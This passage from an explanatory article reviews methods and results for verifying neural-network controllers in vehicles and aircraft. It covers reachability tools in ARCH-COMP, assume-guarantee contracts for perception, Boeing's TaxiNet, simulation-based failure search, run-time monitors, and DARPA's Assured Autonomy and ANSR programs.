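The team then ran each 21-ray network ten times in a real hallway of the same dimensions. With most of the reflective surfaces covered, 109 of the 120 runs were safe, but with them uncovered, only 76 were. A laser ray that bounces off a shiny surface doesn't return, so the car detects open space where there is a wall. Of the networks that Verisig had verified, one had no safe runs out of ten and another had two.

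When the surfaces were covered, the seven verified networks drove safely in 64 of 70 runs (91%) and the five unverified ones in 45 of 50 (90%). These results don't really support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification was strongly correlated with safe driving under these conditions. They do show that the model was fairly accurate without reflections.

A closed-loop proof covers only the plant as modeled, the chosen starting set and the chosen length of time. In this case, the proofs covered seven seconds from starting positions within a 20-centimeter strip, and the model included no shiny surfaces. The proofs were valid for the modeled hallway, but the real one had shiny surfaces.

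Even a small change to the model of the physical system can invalidate a safety proof. Tran and colleagues used NNV to analyze a network that controls a car's speed when the car ahead brakes hard. With a linear model of the cars, NNV proved that the network keeps a safe distance for five seconds if the car ahead starts at 27 to 30 meters per second. When they added a friction term that changes each car's acceleration by less than 0.05 meters per second squared, NNV found failures in every speed range. Tran and colleagues blame the network's training, which used the model without friction. The original proofs probably also had very little margin.

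### What tools could do in 2026

ARCH-COMP is an annual competition for tools that verify physical systems and their controllers. Its neural network category began in 2019. The *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (2019) covered three tools, including NNV and Verisig, and five problems. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 problems. The organizers run all the tools on the same hardware but don't rank them. The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

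The table gives the time each tool took to prove the specification for some of the problems. It leaves out immrax, which attempted only five of the 12, all with continuous control.

| Problem | States | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | Undecided |
| Double pendulum (less robust controller) | 4 | Undecided | 67 s | 825 s |
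| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Undecided | No result | Undecided |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | Undecided |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |

The quadrotor is a small helicopter with four rotors, and its network has to bring it to a given altitude within five seconds. CORA analyzed the whole set of starting states at once. CROWN-Reach split the set into 1,024 pieces, so its analysis took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the result only for a set one hundredth as wide in each direction.

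Nobody has solved the docking problem, though it has a third as many states and its plant is linear. A network steers one spacecraft toward another, and the speed limit drops as they get closer. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the shape of this limit, which depends on square roots of sums of squares rather than a simple range for each state. That can't be the whole explanation, because CORA's reachable set grew out of control before the limit mattered. The starting set also leaves little margin. At its closest corner, a spacecraft can start at 0.396 meters per second when the limit is 0.403, so even a slight over-approximation will exceed the limit. JuliaReach did succeed on a version with half the range of starting velocities.

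On the same problems and hardware, the four returning tools proved, disproved and left undecided essentially the same cases as Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) reported in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*. The main improvement was that JuliaReach took 14 minutes on the double pendulum instead of 40. NNV took part in 2025 but not in 2026, although Ladner and colleagues list a new version that also covers video and small changes to a network's weights.

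### Training controllers that are easier to verify

In the navigation problem, a robot has six seconds to get around an obstacle and reach a goal. The two networks have the same structure, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and both meet the specification. They differ only in how they were trained. Standard training adjusts a network's weights using one state at a time. The designers trained the robust network on small sets of states and also penalized outputs that varied too much within a set.

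This made CORA about 180 times faster. CROWN-Reach needed 25 pieces instead of 640, and JuliaReach, which had failed before, completed a proof in under eight seconds. No change to a verification tool between 2025 and 2026 had a comparable effect. The evidence comes from only one pair of networks on one problem, but a plausible explanation is that the reachable set stays narrow when nearby states lead to similar commands.

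The Pennsylvania team tried something similar in 2019, penalizing sharp steering on the straight sections during training, partly to get networks that Verisig could handle. Even so, one of their two training algorithms produced six networks that were much more sensitive to the starting position, and Verisig failed on four of them.

This approach requires control over the training, so engineers can't use it to verify a network that somebody else has already trained.

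### Measured against DARPA's targets

The largest plants in the 2026 competition had 12 states, with one network in control at a time. That is below Neema's illustrative first-phase target of 20 dimensions and far below the final target of 100 dimensions with several learned components.

The competition doesn't mark the limit of what can be verified, because its organizers chose problems that several tools could attempt and reused them to compare results from year to year. A team that designs its method around one system may get further. The number of dimensions is also a crude measure of difficulty. As Ivanov and colleagues noted in 2018, tools for linear systems without networks could already handle a few thousand states. The difficulty comes from combining a network with nonlinear equations of motion over many control periods, and every tool can fail on such a system even when it has only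 four states.

For the program's undersea platform, Karsai and colleagues report a "one-step" verification that the vehicle does not hit an obstacle. The analysis covered the network that sets the vehicle's speed and heading, together with the vehicle's equations of motion. It did not cover the network that interprets the sonar images and supplies the obstacle's location to the first network.

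## From verified parts to a safe vehicle

The undersea analysis left out the sonar network, but engineers can still use the analysis if they state exactly what the network has to do. This is the idea behind assume-guarantee reasoning, the main method for combining results about components into a claim about the whole vehicle.

### Splitting the proof in two

Engineers first divide the system. One part, M₁, contains what they can model well, usually the controller and the plant. The other, M₂, contains the sensor and the perception network. They choose a condition A on the estimates that M₂ sends to M₁, and then try to prove two statements:

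1. M₁ is safe whenever the estimates meet A.
2. The estimates from M₂ always meet A.

If both are true, the whole system is safe. In the language of contracts, A is what M₁ assumes and what M₂ guarantees.

Take the controller that halves x every period, and let x be a car's distance from the centerline in meters, positive to the right. This time the controller has no direct measurement of x. A camera network reports x + e, where e is the network's error, so the position one period later is

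x′ = x − 0.5(x + e) = 0.5x − 0.5e

Let A be |e| ≤ 2, and suppose the car starts within 2 meters of the centerline. Then

|x′| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.5|e| ≤ 1 + 1 = 2

The car is still within 2 meters after one period, so the same argument applies to every later period. A higher limit on e would not work, because a constant error of −2.2 would carry the car toward a point 2.2 meters to the right. The proof does not depend on how many parameters the network has.

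In practice the network may be accurate only while the car is near the centerline, but the proof that the car stays there relies on the network being accurate. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, note that such circular contracts are sound if the proof moves forward through time. Here, an accurate estimate now keeps the car within 2 meters of the centerline for the next period, which makes the next estimate accurate too.

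### Describing every possible image

The remaining step is to prove that |e| ≤ 2 for every picture the camera could take from within 2 meters of the centerline. A verifier needs a mathematical description of that set of pictures, which nobody knows how to write. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of requiring a network to recognize every image of a car five meters ahead. Those images depend on what the car looks like, the weather and everything else on the road.

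A color picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers. A specification that let them all vary freely would cover mostly noise, and no network could meet A for those inputs. Allowing only small changes to known pictures would exclude most real pictures.

Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu suggested building the set from training data. Their method groups similar inputs that have the same correct answer, uses a verifier such as Reluplex to prove that the network's answer stays the same throughout each group's region, and lists the proven regions in the network's contract. For ACAS Xu it produced 177 regions, although 52 of them ruled out only particular wrong answers. But an ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, and regions around camera images would miss most real frames, as local robustness proofs do.

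Another option is to replace the camera with something a verifier can analyze. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a second network to generate the view from a taxiing aircraft's wing. Its inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for variations such as how visible the centerline is. They connected it to the steering network to form a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves toward the center, but only for images the generator can produce. The generator was trained on 10,000 simulated pictures of one 200-meter stretch of runway.

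Later work has mainly made these proofs tighter. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removed the extra random inputs, which had forced verifiers to consider images that the real camera would never take. On a four-dimensional balancing problem, splitting the starting set better also reduced the undecided share from 21.88% to 8.18%. These are still proofs about the generator, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety with a generator doesn't guarantee safety in the real world.

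Geometric methods can do better when the scene is simple enough. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, start from a flat object of known shape, such as a stop sign or a runway marking, and calculate what a given camera should record from each position. This lets them certify a limit on the error in the estimated position, which is what A requires. The limit applies only while the whole object is in view and the processed black-and-white picture is close enough to the calculated one. A pedestrian has no fixed, flat shape, so the method doesn't help the automatic brake.

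### Working backward from the rest of the vehicle

Since A is so hard to prove, it makes sense to require as little as possible of the network. In the centerline example, |e| ≤ 2 is stricter than necessary, because the car will be within 2 meters next period exactly when |x − e| ≤ 4. When the car is on the centerline, the network's estimate can therefore be off by up to 4 meters in either direction. When the car is 2 meters to the right, its estimate can be anywhere from 0 to 8 meters to the right. The condition |x − e| ≤ 4 is the weakest assumption that guarantees safety, because a network keeps the car safe if and only if it meets that condition.

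*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) shows how to compute the weakest assumption automatically. Its case study is TaxiNet, an experimental network that Boeing developed for DARPA's program. TaxiNet uses a camera picture to estimate an aircraft's heading and its distance from the centerline, and a conventional controller steers accordingly. The aircraft must stay within 8 meters of the centerline and within 35 degrees of straight ahead.

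They divided position and heading into three ranges each, which makes nine possible estimates, and modeled the controller and aircraft as a machine with 99 states. The algorithm starts from the violations and works backward to find the estimates that could lead to them. The resulting assumption had only 7 states and took less than a tenth of a second to compute. With 101 position ranges, the model had 92,709 states, the assumption had 301, and the computation took 82 seconds.

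Engineers can also turn the result into requirements for individual pictures. When the aircraft is to the right of center and heading farther right, only three of the nine estimates are acceptable, and all three make the controller turn left. When it is to the right but pointing straight ahead, six are acceptable, and the other three would cause a right turn. TaxiNet can therefore make many mistakes without endangering the aircraft. Păsăreanu and colleagues' industry partner used these specifications to help develop requirements for the network.

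This proves only the half of the argument about M₁. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the camera and TaxiNet meet the assumption, so they use the assumption as a run-time monitor. The monitor checks the sequence of estimates and aborts if the assumption doesn't allow that sequence. It works without the aircraft's true position because the modeled aircraft starts from a known place and responds to each command in only one way. A real aircraft would be less predictable if it skidded or met a gust of wind.

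Within the model, the monitor guarantees safety. But the longer the aircraft taxis, the closer the probability of an abort gets to 1. A more accurate network only slows this increase.

More recent work divides proof and testing in the same way. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses a perception contract, which gives a set of acceptable estimates for each true state. Engineers can prove that the controller is safe with every estimate in the set, but can only test whether a real network's estimates stay in it. Miao and colleagues learned the reverse mapping, from an estimate to the states that could have produced it, and had a cruise-control system act on the riskiest of those states. This prevented safety violations in 33 of 45 simulated scenarios that had been unsafe without it. They attribute the violations in the other 12 to errors in the learned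 mapping.

DARPA's final target was four to six learned components in one vehicle, which would require combining several such contracts. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes contracts with probabilities attached, but tests them on one component at a time and leaves combining them to future work.

### Estimating how often perception fails

Engineers who can't prove anything about the camera and network can still measure how often the network's answers are wrong. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues ran TaxiNet on 11,108 pictures and counted its answers for each true position and heading. When the aircraft pointed roughly straight ahead, TaxiNet chose the correct heading range 67.5% of the time. The researchers combined these frequencies with the models of the controller and aircraft to calculate the probability that the aircraft would leave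 the taxiway within a given number of steps.

The calculation is rigorous, but it relies on measured frequencies, so it assumes that the pictures are a representative sample of what the camera will record in service and that conditions don't change. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by separating bright pictures from dark ones. The table gives the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centerline in 40 steps. Each figure is the worst case over all starting conditions in which the aircraft is at least 90% likely to be centered and pointing straight ahead.

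| First 20 steps | Last 20 steps | Probability of error |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 0.030 |
| Bright | Dark | 0.323 |
| Dark | Dark | 0.551 |
| All pictures pooled | All pictures pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled estimate is ten times too high for bright conditions and much too low for dark ones. Separating the pictures by condition fixes this, but only for the conditions someone thought of.

### Searching for failures in simulation

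Berkeley's VerifAI toolkit runs the complete system in a simulator and is used to search for conditions that make it fail, not to establish that it is safe. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) applied it to an early version of TaxiNet, varying the aircraft's starting position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. The aircraft started up to 8 meters from the centerline and had to get within 1.5 meters of it in 10 seconds, then stay there until the 30-second run ended.

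In about 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met this requirement only 55.2% of the time, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of runs. It did badly in the early morning and where another runway crossed its own. It also did badly on clear afternoons, even though the runway was brightly lit. The team suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which moves across the picture after noon. When they turned shadows off in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

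They also reran the failures using the true position and heading instead of TaxiNet's estimates. Every run then met the requirement, so the network, not the controller, had caused the failures.

The team retrained TaxiNet on new pictures, using training sets of the same size as the original.

| Training pictures | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
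| Random sample of conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread sample of conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra pictures of the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version did better at the crossing, though it still typically strayed several meters there, and it did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. In another experiment, the team continued training the version with an 82% success rate on extra pictures of the crossing, and its success rate fell to 73%. Fremont and colleagues concluded that a 14% failure rate was "clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system", but noted that TaxiNet was a prototype Boeing didn't intend to deploy.

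A failure in a realistic simulator is solid evidence of a problem, but finding no failures is much weaker evidence of safety. If all 4,000 random runs had succeeded, the formula Kalra and Paddock used for road tests would give 95% confidence that no more than about one run in 1,300 fails, and only for that simulator and mix of conditions. A search that concentrates on likely failures doesn't support even this figure, because its runs are not a random sample.

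### The vehicle demonstrations of 2020

In January 2020, DARPA reported on the demonstrations that ended Phase 1. The teams had used some of their tools before running the vehicles and others during the runs.

| Vehicle | Before operation | During operation |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's small test aircraft, taxiing | VerifAI analyzed the system in simulation | Monitors detected an obstacle and steered around it, and stopped the aircraft when the camera feed was noisy or blocked |
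| Polaris MRZR, a military off-road vehicle | HRL wrote computer-checked safety proofs for models of the learned components, then predicted failures and confirmed them in simulation | A monitor measured how far the vehicle departed from the model, and LiDAR software picked out obstacles |
| Northrop Grumman's undersea vehicle | Vanderbilt's ALC tools supported design, training and verification | The vehicle followed and inspected a structure on the seafloor without a map |

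Run-time tools produced all the safety responses that DARPA described for the aircraft. The clearest design-time achievement was on the MRZR, whose method for separating ground from obstacles had verified correctness properties. But DARPA didn't say what those properties were, or how many trials or failures any of the vehicles had. The demonstrations therefore show that the tools could work on real machines, but they don't establish how safe those machines were.

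For Phase 2, DARPA planned to make the tools scale better and cover more hazards and environmental changes. Collins Aerospace moved on to collision avoidance between aircraft and planned to verify the learned component alone and in a closed loop. *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, a later summary of the program, lists a toolbox, a research community and a competition for network verifiers among its results.

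### Certification and run-time protection

Collins relied on monitors largely because of certification. Under DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, developers have to show that a program does what its requirements say and nothing else. They trace code back to requirements and measure coverage to find code that the requirements-based tests never reached. Cofer (2020) explains in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that nothing in a learned component's code traces to a requirement in this way. Collins therefore could not rely on coverage to rule out unintended behavior, and Cofer added that it could not "(yet)" rely on formal methods to do so either.

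Collins therefore tried to keep the aircraft safe even when the network behaved unexpectedly. In its taxiing system, three monitors estimate the aircraft's position independently of TaxiNet, one from GPS, one from motion sensors, and one by finding the centerline with conventional image processing. A fourth checks whether the current picture resembles the training data. If the aircraft seems likely to stray too far, the system orders it to slow down or stop. Collins used formal specifications to generate the software that selects a monitor and chooses the response, along with proofs that the software was correct. In one test, engineers trained the network only on morning pictures and ran it at four in the afternoon, and the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

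This moves the formal proof from the network to the much simpler software around it. Cofer questioned whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. They can on a taxiway, because GPS and a painted line give independent evidence of position. Doing so would be harder for a network that has to recognize pedestrians.

Collins's design followed an industry standard for unmanned aircraft, ASTM F3269-17, which describes how to keep a complex function within safe limits by monitoring it. In 2020 the aim was still to develop the standard until the US Federal Aviation Administration would accept the monitors as sufficient, so that developers could update the learned component without recertifying the whole aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published its first usable guidance for machine learning in 2021, but only for "level 1"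 applications, which assist a human. In 2023 Păsăreanu and colleagues suggested that probabilities like those they calculated for TaxiNet could help fill a gap in future certification.

### DARPA's assessment in 2022

In June 2022, while Assured Autonomy was still running, DARPA invited bids for a new program. The announcement, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), credits Assured Autonomy with verification tools, monitors, recovery strategies and a framework for assurance cases. It says these new methods had sped up the discovery of defects in learned components.

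According to DARPA, retraining was the only available way to repair a defect in a learned component, and it was not guaranteed to remove the defect or help the component cope with new situations. The attempts to fix TaxiNet at the runway crossing were consistent with this account.

DARPA also wrote that monitoring and recovery ensure safety during operation, but that brittle learned components trigger frequent fallbacks, which make a vehicle less able to accomplish its mission. In the original program's terms, the fallbacks protect safety but reduce liveness.

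DARPA blamed fundamental limitations of learning from data alone. As a remedy, it proposed combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, meaning explicit rules, equations and programs that engineers can read and analyze. Training would alternate between fitting the data and searching for a combination of known rules or equations that reproduces the data. DARPA expected the symbolic part to be easier to check against a specification. It planned to test the approach on an aircraft that maps activity in a dense city without outside help.

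In 2022 this was a hypothesis supported by a few early results. Engineers could write specifications about a symbol such as "pedestrian", but a learned component would still have to connect the symbol to the pixels, and they would still need evidence that it does so correctly.
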